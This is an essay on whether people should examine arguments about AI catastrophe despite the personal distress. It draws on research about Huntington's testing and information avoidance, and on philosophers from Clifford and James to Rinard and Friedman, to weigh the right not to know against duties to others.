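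But these people chose to take the test, and someone who suspects she couldn't bear a bad result can decline it. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that research has largely ignored people who decline testing, partly because they have so little contact with health services. Those who took the test may therefore have been calm because the people who volunteered were the ones more able to cope with a bad result.

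People who decline to examine the arguments may also make worse decisions as a result. *Information Avoidance*, a review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) of research on why people turn down free information, describes a study of Huntington's families by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey. People who knew they were at risk but hadn't taken the test made much the same life decisions as people who knew they didn't carry the gene, even though their average risk was something like 50%.

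Someone who declines to examine the arguments about AI probably still chooses her degree, mortgage and pension as if there were no risk, even if she thinks she is keeping an open mind. This does her almost no harm if the risk is 2%, but if it is 50%, she may regret some of the larger decisions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A blood test for Huntington's disease is almost always decisive. *A Systematic Review of the Psychological Implications of Genetic Testing* describes a rare exception, in which the genetic fault is so slight that the person may never fall ill. A carrier still doesn't know when symptoms will start or how fast they will progress, as *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* points out, but she knows that she has the gene. Someone who studies AI risk for a month, by contrast, may end up with an estimate of 30%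 that a new model or a safety breakthrough could later change.

That difference probably makes examining the arguments more painful than taking the test. Golman and colleagues describe "Happily hopeless", a study in which Dylan Smith and colleagues followed people whose surgeons had rerouted their bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Some of the operations were permanent and others were potentially reversible. The researchers asked the patients how happy they were a week, a month and six months after the operation.

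Patients with a permanent opening became happier until they were about as happy as the general population. Those whose opening might still be reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. Hope seems to have stopped them from adapting.

A person with a p(doom) of 30% resembles the patients who were still waiting. She has good reason to hope, so she can't grieve once and move on. The evidence that people adapt to bad news is only partly reassuring, because most of it is about news that doesn't change.

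Clinics also prepare people for the result. British patients usually have several consultations about what the test means, who can support them and how they would cope with a positive result. Many people come across the arguments about AI risk alone, on a phone. They could prepare in similar ways, for example by choosing a calm month, telling a friend and deciding beforehand when to stop reading.

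For the calculation, the most important difference between the Huntington's test and the AI arguments is in B. A woman who learns that she carries the Huntington's gene can use the result when she decides whether to have children, but she can't change whether her brother carries it. A person who comes to believe that AI is dangerous might help to protect everyone, even if her chance of making a difference is tiny. The data from Huntington's clinics are therefore useful mainly for estimating D, the distress, and can't show whether examining the arguments is worthwhile for someone who could help.

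### Why people misjudge how they would feel

A person has to predict her own D, and people predict their feelings poorly. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected that being denied tenure, a permanent university post, would make them unhappy for years. But academics who had been denied tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it.

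George Loewenstein and two colleagues found a similar error among people waiting for HIV test results. These people expected a positive result to distress them more than it distressed people who had received one a few weeks earlier. They also expected a negative result to bring more joy than it did.

Psychologists offer two main explanations for why people overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings. One is that people concentrate on the event and forget that everyday activities, such as cooking dinner, will also occupy them. Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked students how they would feel after their university team won or lost a match. Students who first wrote down how they would spend the following days made less extreme predictions. The other explanation is that people overlook how readily they reinterpret bad events, for example by deciding that they never liked a university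 that rejected them.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had exaggerated the error. They said that participants asked to predict their feelings often thought the question meant how they would feel when thinking about the event, but later reported how they felt in general. Someone can correctly predict that thinking about a lost election will upset her and still feel cheerful in general the next week. Wilson and Gilbert rejected this explanation, so the size of the error is uncertain.

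People don't get used to everything. In 2004 Richard Lucas and colleagues reported that Germans who lost their jobs were, on average, still less satisfied with their lives years later, even after finding work. A high AI risk estimate might be more like unemployment than a failed tenure application, because people keep reading about the risk in newspapers.

Someone who avoids the arguments because she expects years of misery is probably too pessimistic, unless she has reacted that way before. Enthusiasts can be too optimistic. Some of the people therapists described to Rodriguez felt a high when they first accepted the arguments, and presumably few of them predicted the exhaustion that followed. A newcomer could predict her own reaction better by asking several people how they feel two years after accepting the arguments, including at least one who has left the field.

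### Paul's objection

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person can't forecast what some experiences would be like for her, because they are too unlike anything she has known. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Vampires all recommend it, but a human can't imagine it properly, and it might change what she values. Paul thinks having a first child is a real-life example.

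If she is right, the problem is with D itself, because the formula requires a number that a person can't estimate by imagining how they would feel. A high risk estimate could also change the standard by which they judge the result. Someone who cares mostly about a peaceful life before examining the arguments may afterwards care mostly about preventing a catastrophe, and be glad to know about the risk despite sleeping badly. Their decision about whether to look can't satisfy both sets of priorities.

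Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied that people can treat this like any other uncertainty. The woman can give a probability to each level of distress the belief might cause, without needing to know which one she would feel. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the distress would be 4, a 40% chance that it would be 15 and a 10% chance that it would be 40. The average is 12, and with the other numbers unchanged, looking is worthwhile if B is more than 7. She can base the probabilities on what happened to other people like her.

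Paul objects that a person who chooses this way defers to statistics about strangers on an intimate decision. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. That question may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but it is an odd one to ask about dread, because few people would want to discover what dread is like for its own sake.

Pettigrew's reply seems stronger in this case, because learning about AI risk isn't much like becoming a vampire. Most adults have already been afraid of something they couldn't control, and many remember a cancer scare or the Cold War. These memories provide some information, though they are imperfect guides. The harder practical problem is that nobody has good figures on how people with high risk estimates fare, so any probabilities assigned to the outcomes would be guesses.

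Paul's point about changing values is harder to answer. Even with perfect figures on distress, the woman wouldn't know how much weight to give the person she might become. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends Good's approach to people who can refine their values before they choose, and finds that they can expect to benefit from doing so. While she is still calm enough to think about it, she could at least ask herself whether she would rather be warned or be happy.

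### When people decline to know

People often make this choice without calculating anything. Psychologists and economists call it "information avoidance" when people decline to learn something available and relevant because of how it would make them feel or what they might then have to do. Golman and colleagues count it as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. Someone who has never heard of AI risk isn't avoiding the arguments, and neither is a nurse on double shifts who has no time to read them.

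Some people will even pay not to know. In an experiment by Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the milder of two herpes viruses, and 16% did the same for the more serious one.

People are much more willing to find out about a risk when they can do something about it. Ilan Yaniv and colleagues asked people whether they would take tests for hypothetical genetic diseases. Between 33% and 47% said yes when there was no treatment, and between 80% and 93% when there was one. The disease's prevalence and the test's accuracy made no clear difference. If people treat AI risk the same way, learning that there is useful work for her may make someone more willing to read the arguments, while a more rigorous proof of the danger might not.

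Distraction makes it easier to avoid information. Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann found that people waiting to learn whether they would receive electric shocks were more inclined to avoid the answer if they could play a quiz game in the meantime. A busy person has plenty of ways to avoid thinking about AI and may not notice that she is doing it.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel use a broader term, "deliberate ignorance", for any conscious choice not to seek or use information. They point out that people do this for many reasons, such as keeping a surprise, judging a job candidate fairly or escaping responsibility. So we can't infer someone's motive just from their refusal to read about AI risk. One person may fear panicking, while another suspects she would feel obliged to leave a job she loves.

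Such refusals are normal for bad news that people can't change. In 2017 Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero reported surveys that asked more than 2,000 German and Spanish adults questions such as whether they would want to know when their partner would die. Between 85% and 90% didn't want to know about bad events. The questions were hypothetical and assumed certain answers, which nobody can give about AI, but the results suggest that a person who would rather not hear a date for the end of the world isn't unusually timid.

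Golman and colleagues don't think avoiding information is always a mistake. How people feel about their beliefs is part of their welfare, and someone at risk of a genetic disease may live happily for years without taking the test. But avoidance can also make people worse off by their own standards. The paper cites research in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or disappearing.

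People also avoid information that threatens something they have already invested in. A surgeon ten years into her training has a reason to avoid arguments that AI may make it pointless. An engineer who gave up a permanent job and moved to San Francisco to work on AI safety has a similar reason to avoid the sceptics' arguments. If they persuaded her, she would feel considerably worse about the three years she has spent on that work, even though she would feel better about the future.

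## Whether personal cost is a legitimate reason not to look

A person may be happier if she never examines the arguments about AI risk, but she could still be wrong to avoid them, particularly if her ignorance harms others. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether the comfort a belief brings can justify holding it or refusing to test it.

### Clifford's shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrant families to sea in an old ship. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, which makes him unhappy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come through many storms, trusts Providence to protect the passengers and dismisses his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It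 sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford held the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he had convinced himself the ship was safe by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he still would have had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

Clifford extended this verdict to everybody. A labourer who shares his opinions in the village alehouse and a mother who teaches hers to her children both affect what other people believe, and careless belief becomes a habit. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He was especially harsh on people who protect a belief by deliberately avoiding books and company that might challenge it. He also said that a man too busy for the long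 study a question requires "should have no time to believe" an answer to it.

A woman who closes an article about AI because it frightens her isn't in the shipowner's position. She hasn't persuaded herself that AI is safe, and no passengers depend on her. She comes closer to his position if she then assures her worried son that the article is baseless.

The Spectator objected in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using the shipowner to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. Thomas Kelly, in *Varieties of Evidentialism* (2025), thinks that a case so favourable to Clifford can't support a rule without exceptions. Kelly imagines believing, against the evidence, that his football team will win its next match. If he gambles away his family's money on it, he has acted like the shipowner. If he just watches the match from his couch, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. Clifford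 would say that he has made himself more credulous, but Kelly sees no reason to assume that a careless belief about football makes someone careless when the stakes are high.

Kelly's objection seems right, but it leaves Clifford with a narrower rule that is much harder to dispute: people shouldn't talk themselves into a comfortable belief when others will bear the consequences if it is false.

### James and choices that can't wait

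William James, in his 1896 lecture *The Will To Believe*, defended believing more than the evidence proves, but only for what he called genuine options. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2* reprints an extract in which he says that a genuine option must be living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both possibilities seem real to the person choosing, and forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. Princeton University's course notes, *The Will to Believe*, illustrate a momentous option with a friend who rings to offer a free year-long tour of Europe and Asia to anyone who says yes at once.

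When evidence can't settle such a choice, James thought people could let their hopes settle it. People want to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, but these aims can conflict, because someone who always suspends judgement makes no mistakes but misses many truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound. He also pointed out that believing something sometimes helps make it true. A man who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him will behave more warmly, and is more likely to make a friend.

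None of this helps a person who hasn't looked at the arguments about AI. James lets people choose what to believe only when the evidence can't settle the question, and she doesn't know whether that is the case here. Her confidence that humanity will survive also won't do much to make it survive.

James is more helpful to someone who has already looked at the arguments. Suppose a 38-year-old woman who wants a child has read about AI risk for a year and can't honestly narrow her estimate further than 5% to 40%. She can't wait for the experts to agree, because by then she may be unable to have a child. James would allow her to go ahead in the belief that things will turn out well. A follower of Clifford could reply that she can decide without believing anything about the outcome. Clifford said that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief.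 This answer seems better for her, because she can have the child and still notice if the evidence gets worse.

### Could a comforting belief be rational?

Some recent philosophers have dropped James's restriction to questions that evidence can't settle. In *No Exception for Belief*, Susanna Rinard (2017) imagines someone who gets a book reporting that time in nature, music and belief in an afterlife are all associated with happiness. She also gets a machine with three buttons. One takes her to a rainforest, another plays a favourite CD, and the third makes her believe in an afterlife, although her evidence is strongly against one.

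Almost everyone would agree that it can be rational for someone to spend a week in the rainforest because it will make her happy. Rinard argues in *Equal Treatment for Belief* that the standard for rational action, whatever it turns out to be, also applies to belief, and that people should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?"

Rinard still thinks evidence matters, because true beliefs are usually more useful than false ones. Someone who wants to hear a lecture, for example, has to know where and when it is. But she compares a person who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in tune. Singing in tune is normally sensible, but it would be foolish if a tyrant had threatened to torture the singer unless he sang out of tune. A more realistic case is a seriously ill patient who is more likely to survive if she believes she will. Rinard finds it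 plausible that optimism is rational for the patient even if the medical evidence is equivocal.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, defends this by asking what would make a person change her mind. An agnostic decides that she would be better off believing in God, so she immerses herself in religious life until she believes. A despot then takes power and begins to persecute believers. Her belief is now a liability, but she will probably keep it. If the despot had arrived before she came to believe, she would have stopped trying. The benefits were therefore her reason for trying to believe, but not her reason for believing. Kelly thinks this shifts the burden of proof to his opponents, but says it doesn't prove his case. Rinard argues that beliefs can rest on considerations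 other than evidence.

Rinard also accuses evidentialists of inventing a special rule for belief. In *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, Singh denies that they need one, because every attitude has its own kind of reason. Danger is a reason to be afraid, whereas a £100 reward for being afraid is only a reason to try to frighten oneself. If evidence plays the role for belief that danger plays for fear, evidentialists are treating belief like any other attitude.

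Fear shows how close the two sides are in practice. Kelly describes a person facing a wild beast that is more likely to attack if it smells fear. The person's fear is appropriate, but she would be safer without it. Rinard suggests that even someone who has done wrong should avoid guilt if it would trigger a debilitating depression that benefits nobody. Suppose a man with a p(doom) of 30% lies awake every night. Kelly could say that his dread is fitting but that he has good reason to get rid of it, and Rinard could say that he shouldn't feel it, but both could recommend therapy.

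They agree just as closely on whether to read about AI in the first place. Kelly accepts that costs and benefits can justify actions that affect a person's beliefs, and reading is such an action. In *Varieties of Evidentialism* he imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot anyone who believes they are in Canada. A man who knows he is in Canada might sensibly take a pill that removes the belief, but the belief doesn't become irrational just because it could get him killed.

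Rinard's view wouldn't excuse the shipowner either. If we judge his belief by the standards we apply to his other choices, his peace of mind matters very little compared with the lives of the families on board.

### Investigating is something people do

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), Jane Friedman raises a puzzle about how ordinary standards of belief fit with good inquiry. Her example is a person standing outside the Chrysler Building to count its windows. Ordinary standards of belief allow the counter to draw conclusions about everyone who walks past, because she has plenty of evidence about them. But she will lose count if she does, so good inquiry requires her to pass up beliefs that her evidence would support.

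Friedman also describes wondering during a walk what the initials "S.S." stood for. She asks whether she should have investigated at once or put the question on hold and kept walking. The answer surely depends partly on how much she was enjoying the walk, even though her enjoyment has no bearing on what the letters mean.

*Inquiry and the epistemic* describes a traditional view that has one set of norms for what to believe and another for how to inquire. Falbo (2023) argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that the norms of inquiry are practical. Friedman disagrees with the traditional division and, as Domínguez explains in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, wants a single set of norms to cover both, even if philosophers have to revise some familiar rules about belief. If Friedman is right, the boundary is less clear, but the expense of finding something out, such as the taxi fare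 to the Chrysler Building to count its windows, still isn't evidence about the answer.

This suggests a position between Clifford's and Rinard's. Distress, lost time and the prospect of having to change careers are legitimate reasons not to investigate AI risk, but they are not evidence about how large the risk is. A person who declines to investigate may therefore suspend judgement or defer to people who have investigated, but she is not justified in concluding that the arguments are bad.

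The same distinction explains what the shipowner did wrong. Refusing to pay for an overhaul would have endangered nobody if he had kept the ship in port. But he declined to investigate, concluded that the ship was sound, and sent people to sea on that basis.

Deferring to experts is often easy. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% over 100 years, comes to about 1.5% over 30 years if the yearly risk is constant. Under the simple two-period model, a person who would otherwise save half her income should then save 49.6%. With the survey's mean estimate of 14.4%, she should save 48.8%. It takes her a minute to learn enough to plan her pension, and she doesn't have to read about how everyone might die.

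She does have to be careful about whom she defers to. If she picks LeCun because his estimate is so low, she is choosing what to believe and then citing him to justify it. Deferring to a large group is safer than deferring to a favourite expert, and ideally she should choose the group before she learns its estimate.

Suspending judgement is harder than it sounds, because someone who declines to examine the arguments may start planning as if the risk were zero without meaning to, as many people who decline the Huntington's test do. Before a large commitment such as a ten-year training programme, she would do better to use someone else's estimate of the risk.

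### Choosing when to stop reading

Someone could follow these rules and still end up believing mostly what she would like to believe. Kelly describes a perfectly rational person who investigates a question further only when her present evidence is unwelcome, hoping that more evidence will support a conclusion she likes better. Her beliefs always fit the evidence she has, but over the years they drift towards whatever suits her.

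A similar policy would work very well on AI risk. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 10% and decides to keep reading until her estimate falls to 5%. Assume that she weighs everything correctly, that her estimate moves in small steps and that she would eventually learn the truth if she read for long enough. She can't expect reading to change her estimate on average. If x is the chance that she gets to stop at 5%, and otherwise she becomes certain of catastrophe, then

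5% × x + 100% × (1 − x) = 10%,

which makes x about 95%. She is almost sure to end up comforted.

But her comforting belief isn't a mistake. If thousands of people followed the same plan on unrelated questions, the thing they feared would be true for about 5% of those who stopped at 5%, as they thought. Each would only have given up the chance to find out whether she was in that 5%. Kelly also gives the example of a parent who can't sleep until a phone call confirms that a child has arrived safely. The parent calls because they want to believe the child is safe, and there is nothing dishonest about that.

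So the objection is partly right. People can influence which beliefs they form by choosing what to investigate, but if they reason well, they can't make themselves overconfident that way. Most people reason less well. They forget that they stopped early, or fail to correct for the slant of authors who publish only reassurance. A reader can guard against both by deciding beforehand what to read, perhaps two essays that argue for a high risk and two that argue against it, and by noting why she stopped.

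Even if the shipowner reasoned perfectly, his passengers would still need him to keep inspecting the ship. If he stopped as soon as he had an honest estimate that it had a 5% chance of sinking, he could miss a rotten plank.

### Fear, flattery and a line of retreat

A frightened person is also a poor judge of whether she should examine the arguments. The decision depends on how likely they are to convince her and how much good she could do if they did, and fear gives her a motive to underestimate both. A senior operations manager might decide that she couldn't help because she is only one person, when AI safety organisations are struggling to fill jobs like hers. She may sincerely believe this, just as Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that his ship was safe.

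Other people have a motive to believe the worst. Clifford noticed that feeling knowledgeable brings a sense of power, which makes people eager to believe and afraid to doubt. He thought they were entitled to enjoy that feeling if they had earned the belief by investigation, but even then they should be glad that humanity had learned something rather than that they possessed a secret. The early excitement that Rodriguez described resembles this feeling. If someone goes on to find a job, a house and most of her friends through AI safety, lowering her estimate would disrupt her life far more than a few bad nights.

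Yudkowsky suggested in his 2008 essay "Leave a Line of Retreat" that before people ask whether a frightening claim is true, they should imagine in detail what they would do if it were. The possibility of losing a job, for example, is less frightening to someone who has worked out how long her savings would last. Once she knows she could cope, she has less reason to avoid evidence that she might lose her job.

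A person can work out how she would respond to a high risk estimate by supposing that it is true, without believing it. According to Kelly, practical considerations can justify supposing something but not believing it. A trainee surgeon might suppose that there is a 30% chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years and ask what she would change. Perhaps she would finish her training, then work four days a week and see her parents more often. She could live with that, so she can read the arguments without feeling that her whole career depends on refuting them.

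People who already hold a high estimate can do the same in reverse. An AI safety researcher might imagine concluding that the risk is one in a thousand. She would have to explain this to her housemates and look for another job, and she might regret three years of work. If she decides that her old employer would take her back and her closest friends would stay, she can consider the sceptics' arguments more fairly.

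The technique is based on Yudkowsky's reasoning about how people flinch, and it could go badly for someone who is prone to panic. The content writer who spent a month searching for reassurance could already picture the worst easily. For someone like her, a practical list of what she would do on Monday is probably safer than a vivid picture of the catastrophe, and she may be better off making the list with a therapist.

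### When clever arguments aren't evidence

Some people decline to follow arguments about AI for a reason unrelated to personal cost. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described it in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He used to read books of fringe ancient history, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He realised that in a field he knew little about, a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything. If false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he can't judge an argument by how good it sounds, so he should keep the view he already had.

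Suppose a woman puts AI risk at 5%, then reads a convincing essay arguing that the danger is real. If she was equally likely to come across such an essay whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should stay at 5%. If she was one and a half times as likely to come across it when the danger was real, her odds should rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, or about 7%. Neither case justifies raising her estimate to 50%.

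Alexander observed that clever people he knew couldn't refute the argument that we live in a simulation, but none of them lived as if it were true, and he thought that was to their credit. He still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, and was glad that a few people took strange ideas seriously enough to check them.

People can easily present fear of a conclusion as modesty about their own judgement. A person can test herself by imagining an equally clever argument for something she would welcome, such as AI curing every disease by 2035. If she would happily accept that argument, doubt about her judgement isn't what stops her from examining the arguments for high risk. She should also be equally wary of clever essays arguing that there is nothing to fear.

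The modest person keeps her earlier estimate, which may not be zero. She can still change it if she sees an experiment she understands, or if sceptical experts change their minds. People who can judge the arguments don't have the excuse. A historian may reasonably say that she can't tell good claims about training neural networks from bad ones, but that claim is much less reasonable from an engineer who trains them for a living.

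### The right not to know, and who depends on the answer

In medicine, a patient's wish not to know has legal weight. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health, and also requires doctors to respect a wish not to be told. The legal scholar Roberto Andorno argued in 2004 that patients have a right not to know because they should control their own lives, but that it can be overridden to prevent serious harm to someone else.

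British hospitals already apply something like this limit to their staff. A doctor who wants to become a surgeon has the right not to know whether she has HIV or hepatitis, and can refuse to be tested, but the hospital then won't let her perform operations in which her blood might infect a patient.

Most private citizens lose little by not examining the arguments, because one vote or one letter to a representative hardly changes the risk. A citizen who finds the subject unbearable can defer to people she trusts, though she has more responsibility if she campaigns or has a large audience. Clifford would add that she shouldn't dismiss the arguments to her neighbours without having examined them.

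A seven-year-old needs his mother to make breakfast and help him with reading, whatever the risk from AI, and he rarely needs her to have an opinion about it. If studying the arguments would leave her too anxious to look after him, his interests are a further reason for her not to study them, at least for now. But if she wants to move the family across the country for a fellowship because she thinks time is short, she owes it to him to check her estimate first, because he would be giving up his school and friends on the basis of it.

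Legislators have much less excuse not to examine the arguments. Millions of people may live under the rules they write, and nobody else can cast their votes. A vote on an AI bill is a forced option in James's sense, since a legislator who abstains still affects the result. She can ask her staff to read the technical papers and question experts who disagree, so she doesn't have to do all the work herself. She also doesn't have to believe the danger is likely. Kelly's example of reasonable supposing is an unlikely disaster that people can survive only if they prepare for it. A legislator can briefly suppose the worst and ask which precautions would be cheap. If she can't bear even that, she can leave the subject to a colleague and give up her seat on the relevant committee.

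An engineer who trains the most powerful AI models is in the position closest to the shipowner's. She earns her living from the work, she understands the models better than almost any outsider, and most of the people who might be killed never agreed to the risk. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon's warning, has at least examined the arguments. A colleague who avoids them because she might then have to resign is protecting her peace of mind at other people's risk. This criticism applies much less to an engineer at the same company who maintains the payroll software.

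Unlike the shipowner, who could have kept his ship in port, she can't stop the company's work by herself. She may think she does more good by staying, because the company might replace her with someone less careful. She could be right, but she can hardly know that without examining the danger she says she is reducing.

Duty can therefore require more of a person than the earlier cost-benefit calculation, which lets a large enough loss to the engineer outweigh a benefit to everyone else. When she is helping to create the danger, her distress is a reason to stop the work but a poor reason to continue it without examining the arguments. Paul's worry that some experiences change what a person cares about makes little difference here, since the same people are exposed to the risk whatever values she ends up with.

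### What persuaders owe the people they persuade

Clifford's essay also describes an island where campaigners accuse the teachers of a minority religion of stealing children. A commission clears the teachers and finds that the campaigners could easily have discovered the truth if they had tried. Clifford blames the campaigners even though they were sincere, and would blame them even if a later inquiry proved them right. Someone who announces online, on a friend's word, that humanity has five years left is making the same mistake, even if the prediction comes true. So is someone who announces that the danger is science fiction without having looked into it.

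People who have examined the arguments still have to say clearly what they found, including which outcome and date their p(doom) refers to. They should also mention how widely well-informed people disagree.

People who try to persuade others also owe them the chance to check the arguments. Daniel Friedman, in *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s*, argues that inquirers have a right to help, a right against interference and a right to influence the course of an inquiry. On this view, the organiser of a course on AI risk wrongs newcomers by steering them away from the best critics or treating every doubt as cowardice, even if the organiser is correct about the risk. Students should be able to spend a session on whether the forecasts are any good, even if it was scheduled for discussing careers.

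If the course encourages people to change careers, it should tell them how likely they are to succeed as well as what is at stake. A student has reason to feel misled if she hears that the world needs her and only later learns how few applicants the fellowships accept, especially if she has already left university.

It is less clear whether persuaders are responsible for the distress itself. A doctor who gives a patient an accurate diagnosis hasn't wronged him by making him miserable, though she would wrong him by shouting it across the waiting room. Posts on social media are more like the shouting, because they reach people indiscriminately. If 100 million people read a warning and one in 100,000 has a severe reaction, that is 1,000 people. A hurricane warning may frighten some people just as badly, and few people think forecasters should keep quiet. But forecasters also tell people where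 to shelter. Someone who warns the public about AI can at least mention what an ordinary person might do, and say that it is all right to do a little and then get on with life.

Children need more protection than adults. International guidelines advise clinics not to test healthy children for Huntington's disease, partly because a child who learns the result loses the chance to decide as an adult whether she wants to know. An eight-year-old who hears that AI will probably kill her family is distressed by it and has no decisions that the information could improve. Parents and teachers have little reason to volunteer their estimates to her. If she asks, they can answer honestly and briefly, and find out what she has already heard. But a 17-year-old is choosing a degree and will come across the subject anyway, so she deserves a proper conversation that includes the reasons to doubt high estimates.

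Adults with anxiety disorders can decide for themselves whether to read about AI risk, and hiding the subject from them would be insulting. Some will want to know, and some need to for their jobs. But a person who already checks the news compulsively may learn almost nothing from another frightening article and lose a night's sleep over it. A friend who knows this can ask whether she wants to talk about AI before bringing it up, and let her choose when to stop. A friend who keeps sending links after she has asked for a break is no longer informing her of anything.
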